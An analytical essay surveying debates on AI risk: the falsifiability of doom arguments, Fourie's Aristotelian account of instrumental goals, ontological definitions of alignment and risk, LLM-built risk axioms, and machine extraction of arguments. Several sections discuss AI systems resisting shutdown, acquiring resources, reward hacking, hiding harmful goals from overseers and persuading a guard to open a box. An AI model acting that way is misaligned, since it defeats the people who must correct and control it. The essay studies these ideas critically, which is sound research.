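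Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour tells us little about a chatbot's motives, because developers trained it to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say something similar about anybody. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we dismiss the idea without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, and we have no comparable experience with superintelligent machines.

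A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If a future system logically implies certain risks, the commenter wrote, it is silly to respond that there is no empirical evidence. This is a fair defence of reasoning about the future, but logic can only establish what follows from the premises. The premise that training gives systems alien goals is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence of some kind.

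In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. responds passage by passage to an essay in which Barnett and colleagues wrote that we rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should have expected much the same behaviour from the systems of 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that an optimist gave friendly behaviour a probability of 95% and a pessimist gave it 80%. Someone undecided between them who observes friendly behaviour should raise their confidence in the optimist's view only from 50% to 54%. The observation is weak evidence against the pessimist's view, but it also gives that view little support, so the pessimist needs other grounds for high confidence in doom.

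Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it would "most naturally predict" plots that we don't observe, and that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite looks human instead of alien. These complaints are hard to combine, because a theory that evidence can count against is at least partly testable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. Both sides could remedy this by stating in advance what they expect from the next systems.

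The two sides also disagree about whether such observations would help in time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control, but not always, and developers can find and correct problems. S.K. replies with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems through several generations and fails to notice when one becomes misaligned. Because the scenario is fictional, it can illustrate how this process might fail but isn't evidence of how likely that failure is.

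The charge of unfalsifiability fits the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law better than it fits most of the arguments in the book. If optimization has not yet killed anyone, a defender can always say that it has not gone far enough. In the town that starts at (1, 9), someone who predicts only that the machine will *eventually* do harm is right, but can't point to any harm while utility is still rising. Observation could refute a more specific prediction, such as that harm will begin at x = 5.

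Setting policy requires the second kind of claim. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in estimating and specifying goals, combined with instrumental convergence, lead to loss of control unless developers limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Such a policy has to specify the limit. In the town example, the right limit is x = 5, but nobody could work that out from the proxy, because it depends on how much people value the clinics.

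## Instrumental goals in an Aristotelian ontology

Limiting how far a system optimizes is one way to restrain instrumental goals such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025), who works at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, questions whether developers should regard these goals as faults. He restates the alignment literature in Aristotle's terms and argues that we may understand the goals as "features to be accepted and managed". He posted the paper in October 2025 and changed one of its central claims in a January 2026 revision.

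### The literature he starts from

Fourie reconstructs a whole literature, beginning with two ways training can go wrong. In *reward hacking*, a system scores better on the reward its developers measure while doing worse at what they want, for example by tampering with the program that calculates the reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system receives correct feedback but learns a different goal, which it then pursues competently in new situations. Fourie describes both as mechanisms through which instrumental goals become visible or harmful. He admits that the evidence from real systems is thin and mostly anecdotal. One of his examples is a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that larger language models expressed a greater desire for power than smaller ones.

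Fourie then makes a stronger claim, citing Omohundro as well as Turner's theorem about optimal policies. He writes that convergent tendencies do not depend on misalignment or badly specified rewards, because they are structural consequences of pursuing goals rationally in an open environment. This agrees with Bostrom in one respect, since a machine that pursues paperclip production exactly as its designers intended would still have a use for more steel. But Fourie's argument depends on what he means by "structural", which is his own word.

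### Beds, saws and oak trees

Aristotle analyses a physical thing as *matter* organized by a *form*. The matter of a bed is wood, and its form is the arrangement that makes the wood a bed. An oak tree also has matter and form, but it is a *natural* thing, with a source of change inside it. It grows toward maturity without anyone deciding that it should. A bed is an *artefact*, and its end, to be slept on, comes from the carpenter. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

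An artefact's end exists mainly in somebody's mind, so other people can use the artefact for their own ends, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver. Fourie takes this point from the philosopher Kathrin Koslicki.

Fourie also needs Aristotle's distinction between *per se* and *accidental* causes. A per se cause produces its effect because of what the thing is, while an accidental cause produces its effect through a coincidence of circumstances. In Fourie's example, a saw's sharpness is the per se cause of its cutting wood, but only an accidental cause of injury when somebody mishandles the saw. The same sharp edge causes both the cut and the injury, so to tell whether a cause is per se, we have to consider what kind of thing the saw is as well as which feature produced the effect.

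Fourie classifies advanced AI systems as inanimate artefacts. Aristotle thought that plants have a nutritive power, which inclines them to feed, grow and so preserve themselves. Artefacts lack this power, so it can't explain an AI system's resistance to shutdown the way it explains an oak healing a wound in its bark.

### From constitution to management

Fourie does not number his premises. The argument of the first version is roughly this:

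1. Advanced AI systems are artefacts, so their ends come from people.
2. The matter and form of an artefact can have effects that its makers did not intend.
3. Instrumental goals are effects of this kind, and they follow per se from the constitution of advanced AI systems.
4. To remove a per se effect, developers would have to change the artefact so much that it could no longer serve its purpose.
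5. Therefore, people should manage and direct instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them.

Suppose a company builds a system to schedule deliveries, and the system starts acquiring extra computing power and avoiding being switched off. Fourie, who reads Omohundro as treating resource acquisition as part of self-preservation, would say that both tendencies are accidental relative to the end the company imposed, punctual deliveries, but follow necessarily from how the system is constituted. On this account, misalignment arises only when the tendencies conflict with what the company wants.

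Fourie's claims get stronger over the course of the paper. He accurately quotes Bostrom's claim that many agents are "likely" to pursue convergent values, but later calls instrumental goals "unavoidable" and says advanced systems will "inevitably" exhibit them. He also says his comparison with Aristotle is structural and makes no metaphysical claims about what AI systems are, yet he later describes these tendencies as essential dispositions, "metaphysically speaking". If the comparison is only an analogy, it can suggest that instrumental goals are unavoidable, but showing that they are requires a separate argument.

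### What the revision changes

In the first version, Fourie traces the tendencies sometimes to the system's natural components and sometimes to its form. The components are an unlikely source, because silicon and copper by nature conduct electricity, heat up and corrode, but don't seek resources or avoid shutdown. If a machine does these things, the explanation must lie in how people and training have organized these materials.

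The revision deals with this problem by reserving "per se" for what the materials do. Fourie now describes an AI system as a nested artefact, one that contains other artefacts, and uses *hypothetical necessity* and accident to explain instrumental goals. Hypothetical necessity is Aristotle's term for what an end requires. To cut wood, a saw must be made of iron or something equally hard, but iron does not by its nature become a saw. Similarly, the task of planning deliveries all month requires something to keep the scheduling system running all month, and that requirement ends when the task does.

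This is closer to the source texts, since Omohundro and Bostrom also argue from goals to means. But it is still too strong, because Bostrom claims only that convergent values would "increase the chances" of success. A student who wants to pass an exam has to take it, while a second textbook would only help. Most of the resources an AI system might acquire would likewise be helpful but not necessary.

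### Does "per se" mean "useful for most goals"?

Fourie sometimes defines an instrumental goal without reference to what a system will do. He quotes a definition by Tom Everitt and colleagues, on which a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. A robot vacuum cleaner that could keep a muddy dog out by pushing a door shut meets this definition, even if its program would never lead it to push the door. The definition concerns only what Thorstad calls goal realization, whereas a per se effect is something the thing actually brings about. To get from usefulness to premise 3, Fourie also needs the premise that advanced systems will notice what is useful and act on it. Bostrom supports part of this premise by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons.

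Fourie's account and Bostrom's also differ on exceptions. Aristotle held that what happens by nature happens always or for the most part, so Fourie can allow some advanced systems that never seek resources. But an acorn that fails to become an oak has usually met with an obstacle, such as drought, whereas Bostrom's exceptions are mostly agents with no reason to pursue the instrumental goal. He thinks self-preservation has instrumental value only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could help achieve it by continuing to exist. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He also thinks that an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort.

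A system can gain or lose these reasons without itself changing. The scheduling system might have a reason to avoid shutdown on Monday but none on Tuesday, once the company has installed a replacement that will do the job equally well. Its matter and form have not changed, so avoiding shutdown can't follow from them alone. Gallow also raises a doubt about self-preservation in agents with random desires. According to *The Veto Variable*, he concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

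The most charitable repair is to say that planning belongs to advanced AI systems per se, and that it leads them to seek resources in some circumstances, just as a sharp saw cuts only when it meets wood. This seems right, but it makes the ability to plan the essential feature, rather than the instrumental goals that planning produces.

An experiment can at least separate a fixed tendency from one that depends on circumstances. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that gives a language model scenarios designed to elicit behaviours such as avoiding monitoring, and adds one of two short instructions. One encourages the model to preserve its ability to act and complete its objective. The other requires transparency and compliance with human overrides. Another model labels the responses, and the measure is the difference between the rates of instrumental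 behaviour:

Δ = Conv(pro) − Conv(anti).

A Δ near zero would suggest that the behaviour is insensitive to such instructions, while a large Δ would mean that one sentence can switch it on or off in a system whose constitution is otherwise unchanged. The test scores only written responses, so it would reveal less about what a system would do if it controlled real resources.

### Is an AI system an artefact in Aristotle's sense?

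Premise 1 adds a classification that is not in the alignment texts, although most readers will accept it without noticing. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents of any kind, regardless of who or what gave them their goals, and he applies it to human beings as well as machines.

Fourie's account corrects a common misunderstanding. People who read that an AI system has a "drive" to survive may imagine something like an animal's fear of death. Bostrom objects to this connotation in a footnote, where he writes that filing a tax return may be a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but we wouldn't normally say that anybody has a drive to do it. Fourie makes the same point central to his account by distinguishing self-preservation in plants and animals from anything that resembles it in an artefact.

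In *The Basic AI Drives*, a talk about his paper on the subject, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture through learning and self-improvement. A machine that rewrites itself seems to have an inner source of change, which is Aristotle's mark of a natural thing. *Examining Aristotle's Substance* (Cooper, 2025) argues that the growing autonomy of AI could justify reinterpreting the line between artefacts and natural substances. Aristotle's own view may leave room for this. *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology* (Lauzon, 2023) finds cases in Aristotle's work that fall between a thing realizing its own nature and someone using it arbitrarily.

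Goal misgeneralization makes the classification harder to apply. Suppose the scheduling system learns to minimize complaints, although its developers wanted punctual deliveries. Nobody imposed that goal, and silicon has no tendency toward it. Fourie can call the goal accidental, but that doesn't explain why the system pursues it so consistently.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Fourie, but other accounts of artefacts would handle this case differently. In *Artefacts as Realizers*, Vaccari and Parente (2026) reject the view that the intended human purpose defines an artefact, and propose describing artefacts by what they bring about. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) mentions accounts that derive an artefact's function from its history of selection and use. On these accounts, minimizing complaints might count as one of the system's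 functions because training selected for it, even though no one intended it. This view is closer to the comparison that Erhardt and others make between training and evolution.

### Managing and eliminating

Even if instrumental goals were per se effects, premise 4 might be false. A petrol engine produces exhaust because of what it is, so no petrol engine can be completely free of exhaust. But the end that people impose on a car is transport, and an electric car provides that without exhaust. Changing what an artefact is defeats its purpose only if no other design would serve that purpose. Engineers would have to determine whether other designs for advanced AI would serve its purpose, because classifying AI as an artefact cannot settle this.

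One possibility, discussed in Fourie's revision, is a shorter planning horizon, which should weaken the reasons for self-preservation. In the off-switch example, a machine that looked only one step ahead was as likely to shut down as to stay on. The example only partly supports Fourie, because such a machine would be of little use for a month of scheduling. Another possibility is a system without a single overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that stories about instrumental convergence tend to assume such a goal, whereas in living things competing concerns limit extreme solutions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent might also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respect for human preferences. Such an agent could have a reason to stay on but a stronger reason to let people switch it off.

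Omohundro would probably agree that people should manage these tendencies but deny that they are inevitable, since he made an exception for drives that designers explicitly counteract. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) compares them to human and animal drives, which we act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. A person on a diet still gets hungry but doesn't have to eat. If "managing" includes this kind of restraint, Fourie's advice departs less from the literature than it appears to. His own abstract describes conventional alignment theory as trying to *limit* resource acquisition and self-preservation, which is not the same as eliminating them.

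Aristotle's vocabulary is more useful to a developer deciding where to intervene. It distinguishes tendencies that come from a system's matter (the hardware), its form (the trained network) and its imposed end (the task), whereas the word "drive" could refer to a tendency from any of these sources. In the scheduling example, replacing the chips would achieve nothing, retraining the network might help, and giving the system one day's deliveries at a time might remove most of its reason to avoid being switched off overnight.

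Fourie's more distinctive advice is to *direct* instrumental goals toward human ends, but Bostrom had already warned against depending on this. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. People might arrange for it to get the most resources by promoting human welfare. But if it later faced a situation where destroying humanity would yield more digits, he wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Fourie makes the problem harder by adding that advanced systems can be expected to have an incentive to hide, for as long as possible, goals that people would consider harmful. Suppose a company trusts its scheduling system because cooperation currently gets the system more computing power. The company would need to know when this was no longer true, and the system would have a reason not to reveal it.

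## Alignment terms in applied ontology

Fourie used Aristotle's categories to reinterpret a body of writing. Applied ontologists build formal ontologies for practical work, such as combining databases that describe the same things in different ways. They could categorize "alignment" and "risk" in more than one way, and the choice affects what would count as making an AI system safe.

### Recasting a definition of alignment

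Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives a short definition of alignment that many others have used. It treats alignment as a relation between an AI, A, and its operator, H, which holds if A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A human assistant who tries hard to do what H wants is therefore aligned even if she misunderstands an instruction. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" and "what H wants" mean when A is a machine.

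LessWrong's reference page *Ontology* describes an agent's ontology as a collection of sets of objects. In its example, Alice and Bob each have a set of things they consider chairs, and they can talk about chairs easily because the two sets are nearly the same. Ben Ihrig's LessWrong post *Clarifying Alignment Fundamentals Through the Lens of Ontology* (2024) recasts this definition by turning the sets into functions. It describes an ontology as a web of concepts, each of which takes in information and returns an output, such as yes or no. The concept "equilateral triangle", for example, takes in whether something is a triangle and how long its sides are.

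Ihrig sorts ontologies by their *grounding*, the information about the world that their concepts can use directly. *Floating* ontologies have no grounding, like a dictionary for someone who knows none of the words in it, and Ihrig puts most formal ontologies in this group. A *personal* ontology consists of one being's internal concepts and depends on that being's perceptions. A *universal* ontology can draw on all the information in the universe, so nobody has one. Ihrig sets floating ontologies aside, so his post takes a term from applied ontology but doesn't use the field's usual categories, such as object and process.

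In this scheme, an agent is a being with perceptions and internal concepts. Its goal is a personal concept that it optimizes for, meaning that it makes situations that satisfy the concept more likely. A human's values are also personal concepts, although Ihrig doesn't explain what valuing is. Personal concepts can be wrong about the world. For instance, a person's concept of an apple responds to a convincing wax apple, whereas a universal concept of an apple would not.

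Ihrig calls a personal and a universal concept that tend to agree a *correspondence*. It is *accurate* if one concept usually predicts the other, and *robust* if it stays accurate while someone optimizes for the personal concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's apple detector has accepted 100 objects, 95 of them real apples. The machine then seeks out 100 more objects that the detector will accept, and 90 of these are wax because wax is cheaper. The share of real apples among all accepted objects falls from 95% to about 53%. The correspondence was accurate but not robust, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

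Ihrig objects that Christiano's definition contains a type mismatch. "What H wants" is a concept in H's mind, and "what A is trying to do" is a concept in A's, so the two can never be exactly the same. His replacement connects them through a third concept. A is *partially aligned* with H if:

1. H values a personal concept P<sub>H</sub>, and A is optimizing for a personal concept P<sub>A</sub>.
2. Some universal concept U is a "faithful translation" of P<sub>H</sub> and has a robust correspondence with P<sub>A</sub>.

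A is *fully aligned* with H if this holds for everything H values and the two have the same priorities.

### What the third concept brings out

The definition requires U because people who want apples want real ones, not just the belief that they have some. One candidate for U is the concept that applies exactly when H would think there is an apple. This concept matches P<sub>H</sub> perfectly, but a machine that achieved it could satisfy H with a wax apple. A faithful translation must therefore differ from a perfect match. Ihrig says he leaves "faithful" unspecified, so the definition keeps much of the vagueness of "what H wants".

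The recast definition also makes alignment depend on the machine's surroundings. If somebody fills the shops with wax apples, a machine that was aligned yesterday may not be aligned today, although its goal is the same. Ihrig calls this paradoxical and infers that alignment holds only within a given domain, so a system that is aligned in familiar conditions may stop being aligned when technology creates new ones.

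Another definition of alignment requires A and H to have the same utility function. Ihrig shows that his definition reduces to this one if both agents have complete information, because P<sub>A</sub>, P<sub>H</sub> and U are then the same concept. The simpler definition thus assumes that neither agent can be wrong about the world, which is not true of any real person or machine. Exposing this assumption is probably the most useful result of his typing.

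Nobody can check directly whether a real system meets Ihrig's definition, because nobody has access to U. He compares this to building a bridge that should last fifty years, where engineers can't observe the result in advance and so rely on models in which they can. His example of such a model is Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a thought experiment by Christiano and others in which an AI guards a diamond and people try to find out whether it believes the diamond is still there. Researchers can stipulate that a thief has taken the diamond and then ask whether a proposed method would reveal the theft. In this case, U is obvious and its value is known. However, the thought experiment requires only an accurate correspondence, and using the AI's concept as a training target could break that correspondence.

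### Apples, oranges and the author's intent

Christiano had anticipated part of this reinterpretation. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The *de re* reading of "A is trying to do what H wants" is that H wants some particular thing and A is trying to do it. This is false, because A is trying to buy apples. The *de dicto* reading is that A aims "to do what H wants", whatever that turns out to be, and this is true. Christiano wrote that he intended the *de dicto* reading and would call A aligned.

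Ihrig says explicitly that he formalizes the *de re* reading. He explains that the intended reading seems much harder to formalize, because the AI itself would probably have to understand translation and correspondence to aim at meeting his definition.

Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. The assistant who buys apples for a lover of oranges is aligned for Christiano but not for Ihrig. A machine built to bring H real apples, whatever H wants, is partially aligned for Ihrig if H happens to want apples, but it isn't trying to do what H wants in Christiano's sense. Ihrig's definition is therefore a different one, not a more exact version of Christiano's, and Christiano's argument for treating motives separately from knowledge doesn't carry over to it.

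Christiano wrote that the *de re* reading "would also be defensible". He liked it less because it brings in problems he considered much less urgent, which would probably need totally different techniques. Ihrig's version is therefore a reasonable account of something people mean by alignment, and he acknowledges the change. But his complaint about a type mismatch is weaker against the definition Christiano intended, because on the *de dicto* reading A needs only a concept *of* what H wants, which need not be identical to one in H's mind.

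The post drew four comments, all in one exchange. A reader objected that a universal ontology is of little use because we can't access it, but that people still judge some ways of finding the truth to be better than others. The reader thought researchers should study cases where neither the human nor the AI knows the answer but people can still evaluate the process. Ihrig replied that a standard can be useful in theory even if nobody can apply it directly, and asked for examples. The reader offered ethics and forecasts of human society 10,000 years from now.

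Ihrig answered that in such cases we compare a process with our own model of the truth. If an elaborate argument concludes that we should kill some man on the street, we infer that the argument is wrong. For distant forecasts, he thought people would have to compare the AI's methods with their own, which might themselves fail over such a long period. He admitted that he was most uncertain about this. The reader's objection seems right about practice, since U defines success but doesn't give a developer a way to recognize it. The objection is harder to apply to the definition itself, because definitions often refer to facts that nobody can check.

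Both definitions also leave open who H is. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* defended a technical meaning of "solving alignment" that does not settle this question, but called that meaning "arguably useless". Treating alignment as a relation at least makes it clear that "this system is aligned" is incomplete without specifying whom the system is aligned with.

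### Dispositions and roles

An applied ontologist normally starts from an existing list of general categories. One widely used list is Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which grew out of the needs of bioinformatics and became an international standard in November 2021. ISO/IEC (2021) describes it as a resource for exchanging information among different kinds of information systems. The standard includes versions of BFO in logical languages that computers can process.

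BFO separates things that last through time, such as an orange and its mass, from processes, such as the orange's ripening. Some properties are exhibited only when a process *realizes* them, and BFO divides these into two kinds. A *disposition* depends on the physical make-up of the thing that has it, its *bearer*. An orange has a disposition to dry out in hot sun, even while it sits in a cool cellar, and it can lose the disposition only by changing physically. A *role* depends on circumstances the bearer doesn't have to be in. If a jury declares the orange the winner of a fruit competition, the orange acquires a role, which it can lose without changing physically.

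In the terms of applied ontology, alignment as Christiano defines it is rather like a disposition, because it depends on the system's motives. Ihrig's definition makes it more like a role, because a change outside the system, such as a delivery of wax apples, can end it.

Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, ask the same question about risk. Their example is a man, Paul, walking under an unstable ceiling. The ceiling's instability is a disposition. In 2021, Barton and a different co-author argued that the risk is that disposition. On that view, the instability is a risk for Paul as long as he finds its possible realization undesirable. If he stops caring, the instability remains but is no longer a risk, much as a person who grows up stops being a child.

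On the new view, the ceiling has a second property, a risk role, which exists because Paul is underneath and is averse to injury. If he walks away or stops caring about injury, the role ceases to exist. The same situation gives his enemy Vladimir, who wants to see him crushed, an opportunity rather than a risk. The risk doesn't depend on Paul's beliefs, so it exists even if he is asleep or doesn't know that the ceiling is unstable.

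The main argument against the earlier view is about what Paul wants to avoid. The instability is realized when the ceiling collapses, but Paul may not mind a collapse as such, and might even enjoy watching one from miles away. He minds getting hurt, which is a different process even if it happens at almost the same time and place. Donato and Barton conclude that the risk is the property realized by the injury, and that this property is a role.

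The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second is less so. Someone who prefers dispositions could say that the ceiling also has a disposition to injure people beneath it, just as a knife has a disposition to cut. That disposition is realized by the process Paul wants to avoid. The better reason to prefer roles is that they explain why the risk ends when Paul leaves the room, even though the ceiling hasn't changed. Donato and Barton acknowledge that the dispute can be seen as being about which of two properties to call "risk". On that view, it is a choice between explications in Carnap's sense, and the better choice may depend on the purpose.

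The account gives only a sufficient condition for risk, because a plant that might catch fire seems to be at risk, although it is doubtful that plants are averse to anything. The account also leaves open whether something immaterial can bear a risk, and the model does not yet include probability or severity.

### "This AI system is a risk to humanity"

Neither paper on risk applies its account to AI takeover, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the sentence "This AI system is a risk to humanity" refers to one particular installation, with its computers and stored network, and that this installation has a disposition to seize resources in ways that would kill people if it gets the chance. The two accounts then differ on what would end the risk.

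| Change | Risk as disposition | Risk as role |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the system and remove the disposition | Risk ends | Risk ends |
| Someone cuts the system off from everything it could use to harm people | Risk remains | Risk ends |
| People stop minding whether they die | Disposition remains but is no longer a risk | Risk ends |
| People forget that the system is dangerous | Risk remains | Risk remains |

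The second row matters most in practice. Christiano distinguishes alignment, which avoids a difference in preferences between an AI and its operator, from techniques such as putting the AI "in a really secure box". A perfect box would remove the risk role but leave the disposition intact. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about a boxed system even if one calls it safe and the other calls it dangerous. But the classification can't show that a box is perfect. If the system could persuade a guard to open it, people would still be exposed and the risk role would remain.

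The illustration also shows problems that are easy to miss in the English sentence. If the "system" is software and not an installation, it can exist in many copies, and it may be the sort of immaterial bearer that Donato and Barton leave for later. "Humanity" would have to be a group of agents with a shared aversion. Their account allows for groups, but some people may not share the aversion, and people who don't yet exist can't have one. Many writers on existential risk think extinction is bad largely because of the future generations it would prevent. On Donato and Barton's account, that loss creates a risk only if someone who exists now is averse to it.

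BFO adds a further difficulty because it admits only classes that have at least one instance at some time in our world's history. If humanity never dies out, there is no class of human extinctions. Donato and Barton meet the same problem with a ceiling that may never fall. They refer to collapses in general, which certainly occur, and specify one that this ceiling takes part in. An ontologist could similarly refer to extinctions, of which there have been many, and specify one that happens to humanity.

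### Translating rules into axioms

Engineers at Siemens have put AI risks into a formal ontology for everyday use. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, starts from a company questionnaire with 33 yes-or-no attributes and 63 rules that determine which hazards apply to a project. Their system builds on AIRO, a public ontology of AI risk concepts, and an internal Siemens extension. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model several generations old by 2026, translated the rules into axioms in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). The program HermiT then checked the axioms and drew conclusions from them.

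One rule flags hallucination, the production of false content, for any system that has an AI model and outputs text, audio, images or video. The model tried three ways of writing such rules. The first defined a class of systems with the relevant risk profile, but used the same name for the class and for an individual hazard, and HermiT rejected the result as inconsistent. The second avoided the contradiction but turned a personnel chatbot into a *kind of* hallucination hazard. The third pattern, which worked, leaves the chatbot a system and links it to the hazard:

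AISystem ⊓ ∃hasModel.AIModel ⊓ ∃producesOutput.(Text ⊔ Audio ⊔ Image ⊔ Video) ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}

The symbol ⊓ means "and", ⊔ means "or", and ⊑ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The formula means that hallucination is a relevant hazard for any AI system with a model and at least one of these outputs.

The second mistake is easy to make in English because we say that a system *is* a risk in the same way that we say it is a chatbot. In Donato and Barton's account, the ceiling is a material object that *bears* a risk. A literal translation of "this AI system is a risk to humanity" would lose the distinction between being a risk and bearing one.

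Goyal and colleagues sort the model's errors into five types:

| Defect | What the model did | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Double use of a name | Used one name for a class and an individual | HermiT |
| Wrong category | Made the chatbot a kind of hazard | HermiT, with a test case |
| Too general a type | Labelled an output "modality" instead of "text" or "audio" | A rule did not fire |
| Wrong identifier | Gave an imported ontology's address the wrong ending | Import into an ontology editor |
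| Mixed files | Put general rules and project data in one file | Problems in the deployment database |

According to the abstract, only a formal reasoner can detect four of the five errors. The paper's breakdown supports only the weaker claim that four are invisible in the written code. In that breakdown, HermiT detects two, one of them with the help of a test case. When the error was too general a type, HermiT correctly inferred nothing from the description it received. The description was wrong, and only someone who expected a hazard to appear would notice.

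The first prototype took hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. The team then tested 50 axioms on two projects. An invented personnel chatbot triggered 42 hazards, and a real voice assistant triggered 11. For a representative 15 axioms, the results matched the experts' assessment exactly.

Two projects are too few to show that the translations are faithful. One rule flags legal restrictions on automated decisions if a system processes personal data and is fully autonomous. If the model had written "or" instead of "and", both tests would have come out the same, because the chatbot meets both conditions and the voice assistant meets neither. A careful reader could find this error in the code, but a consistency check would miss it because the faulty axiom is consistent. The error would mislead people only when they assessed a system that meets just one condition,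 such as a payroll tool that handles personal data under close supervision.

A set of axioms is consistent if they could all be true together. This is a weak requirement. Suppose an ontologist who can't choose between the two accounts of risk writes down both:

Risk ⊑ Role; Risk ⊑ Disposition; Role ⊓ Disposition ⊑ ⊥.

The last axiom means that nothing is both a role and a disposition, which follows from BFO's definitions. Together the three axioms imply that no risks exist, but they don't contradict each other. A reasoner would report an inconsistency only after somebody added a particular risk, such as the one Paul faces.

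Reasoners, like proof assistants, take their axioms as given. HermiT can infer that the chatbot has a hallucination hazard, but the truth of that conclusion depends on whether the experts' rule is good. Whether axioms capture what an author meant depends on the source text. Consistent axioms could express either Christiano's definition or Ihrig's, and the best evidence of which one Christiano meant is his paragraph about apples and oranges.

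## Extracting arguments by machine

In the reconstructions discussed so far, people read the source texts and decided what the premises were. Even at Siemens, where a language model wrote the axioms, experts had written the rules it translated. Some researchers now use language models for the earlier and harder step of finding premises in ordinary speech or prose, which lets them reconstruct hundreds of arguments instead of one. But the models also add premises that nobody stated, and someone has to decide whether the speaker held them.

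### Premises from a podcast

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, had said about AI. They wanted to find out which premises divide optimists from pessimists. The figures below come from their September 2026 revision, which covers 491 episodes, unless otherwise stated. The procedure has five steps:

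1. GPT-4.1 divides each transcript into segments of about 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Two other models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarize the guest's views on the risks and effects of AI. GPT-4.1 compares their summaries with the transcript and writes a final one.
3. Working from the final summary, DeepSeek and Claude each list the guest's conclusions, the premises for each conclusion and the links between them, and then check their own work.
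4. GPT-4.1 picks the better version or combines the two.
5. The models pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and look for the premises where they diverge.

Steps 3 and 4 produced 2,597 chains of premises, with a median of five premises each. The models sort premises into five types, shown here with slightly shortened examples from the output:

- **Factual:** a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
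- **Forecast:** superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- **Causal:** automation produces wealth gaps.
- **Definitional:** true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- **Evaluative:** moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable.

The models label each premise as explicit or implicit, and add an implicit one wherever the stated premises don't lead to the conclusion, on the assumption that the speaker was trying to be coherent. In the revision, 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit, compared with 9.1% of factual ones. We would expect this, since people who argue that AI might kill everyone seldom add that this would be bad. But the figures also depend on how readily the models add implicit premises, and on what the summaries include, since the models work from summaries of the interviews rather than the interviews themselves.

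The two versions of the paper used different models and instructions, and their results show how much this can matter. Both include an argument from the same interview with Yann LeCun. In the first version, the argument has 12 premises, four of them implicit. One of the implicit premises is that gradual development allows time for safety measures. In the revision, the argument has 15 premises, all marked as explicit, including nearly the same claim about gradual development.

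### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The revision compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun's extracted conclusion is that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He argues that engineers made turbojets safe through decades of refinement, without first discovering a general principle of safety. He thinks developers can similarly add guardrails as AI systems improve. Yampolskiy's extracted conclusion is that the problem of controlling a superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. He compares permanent safety to perpetual motion, because it would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

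The models found seven divergences between the two chains. They classified three as roots, meaning divergences that would remain even if the speakers settled one of the others.

| Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through smarter and smarter systems | AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent actors |
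| Causal | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them | Existential risks allow no second chance |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Existential risks allow no second chance |

The other four divergences, including the one between turbojets and perpetual motion, derive from the first.

The models are supposed to report a divergence only if the two claims are incompatible, but one person could accept both claims in any row of the table. For example, AI systems could improve gradually and eventually modify themselves. Many people who worry about extinction also accept that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, but argue that this record is no guide to a risk that allows no second chance. LeCun and Yampolskiy probably disagree about whether the record is a guide, but neither chain contains the premise that would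 express their disagreement. The model put that premise in its description of the divergence instead.

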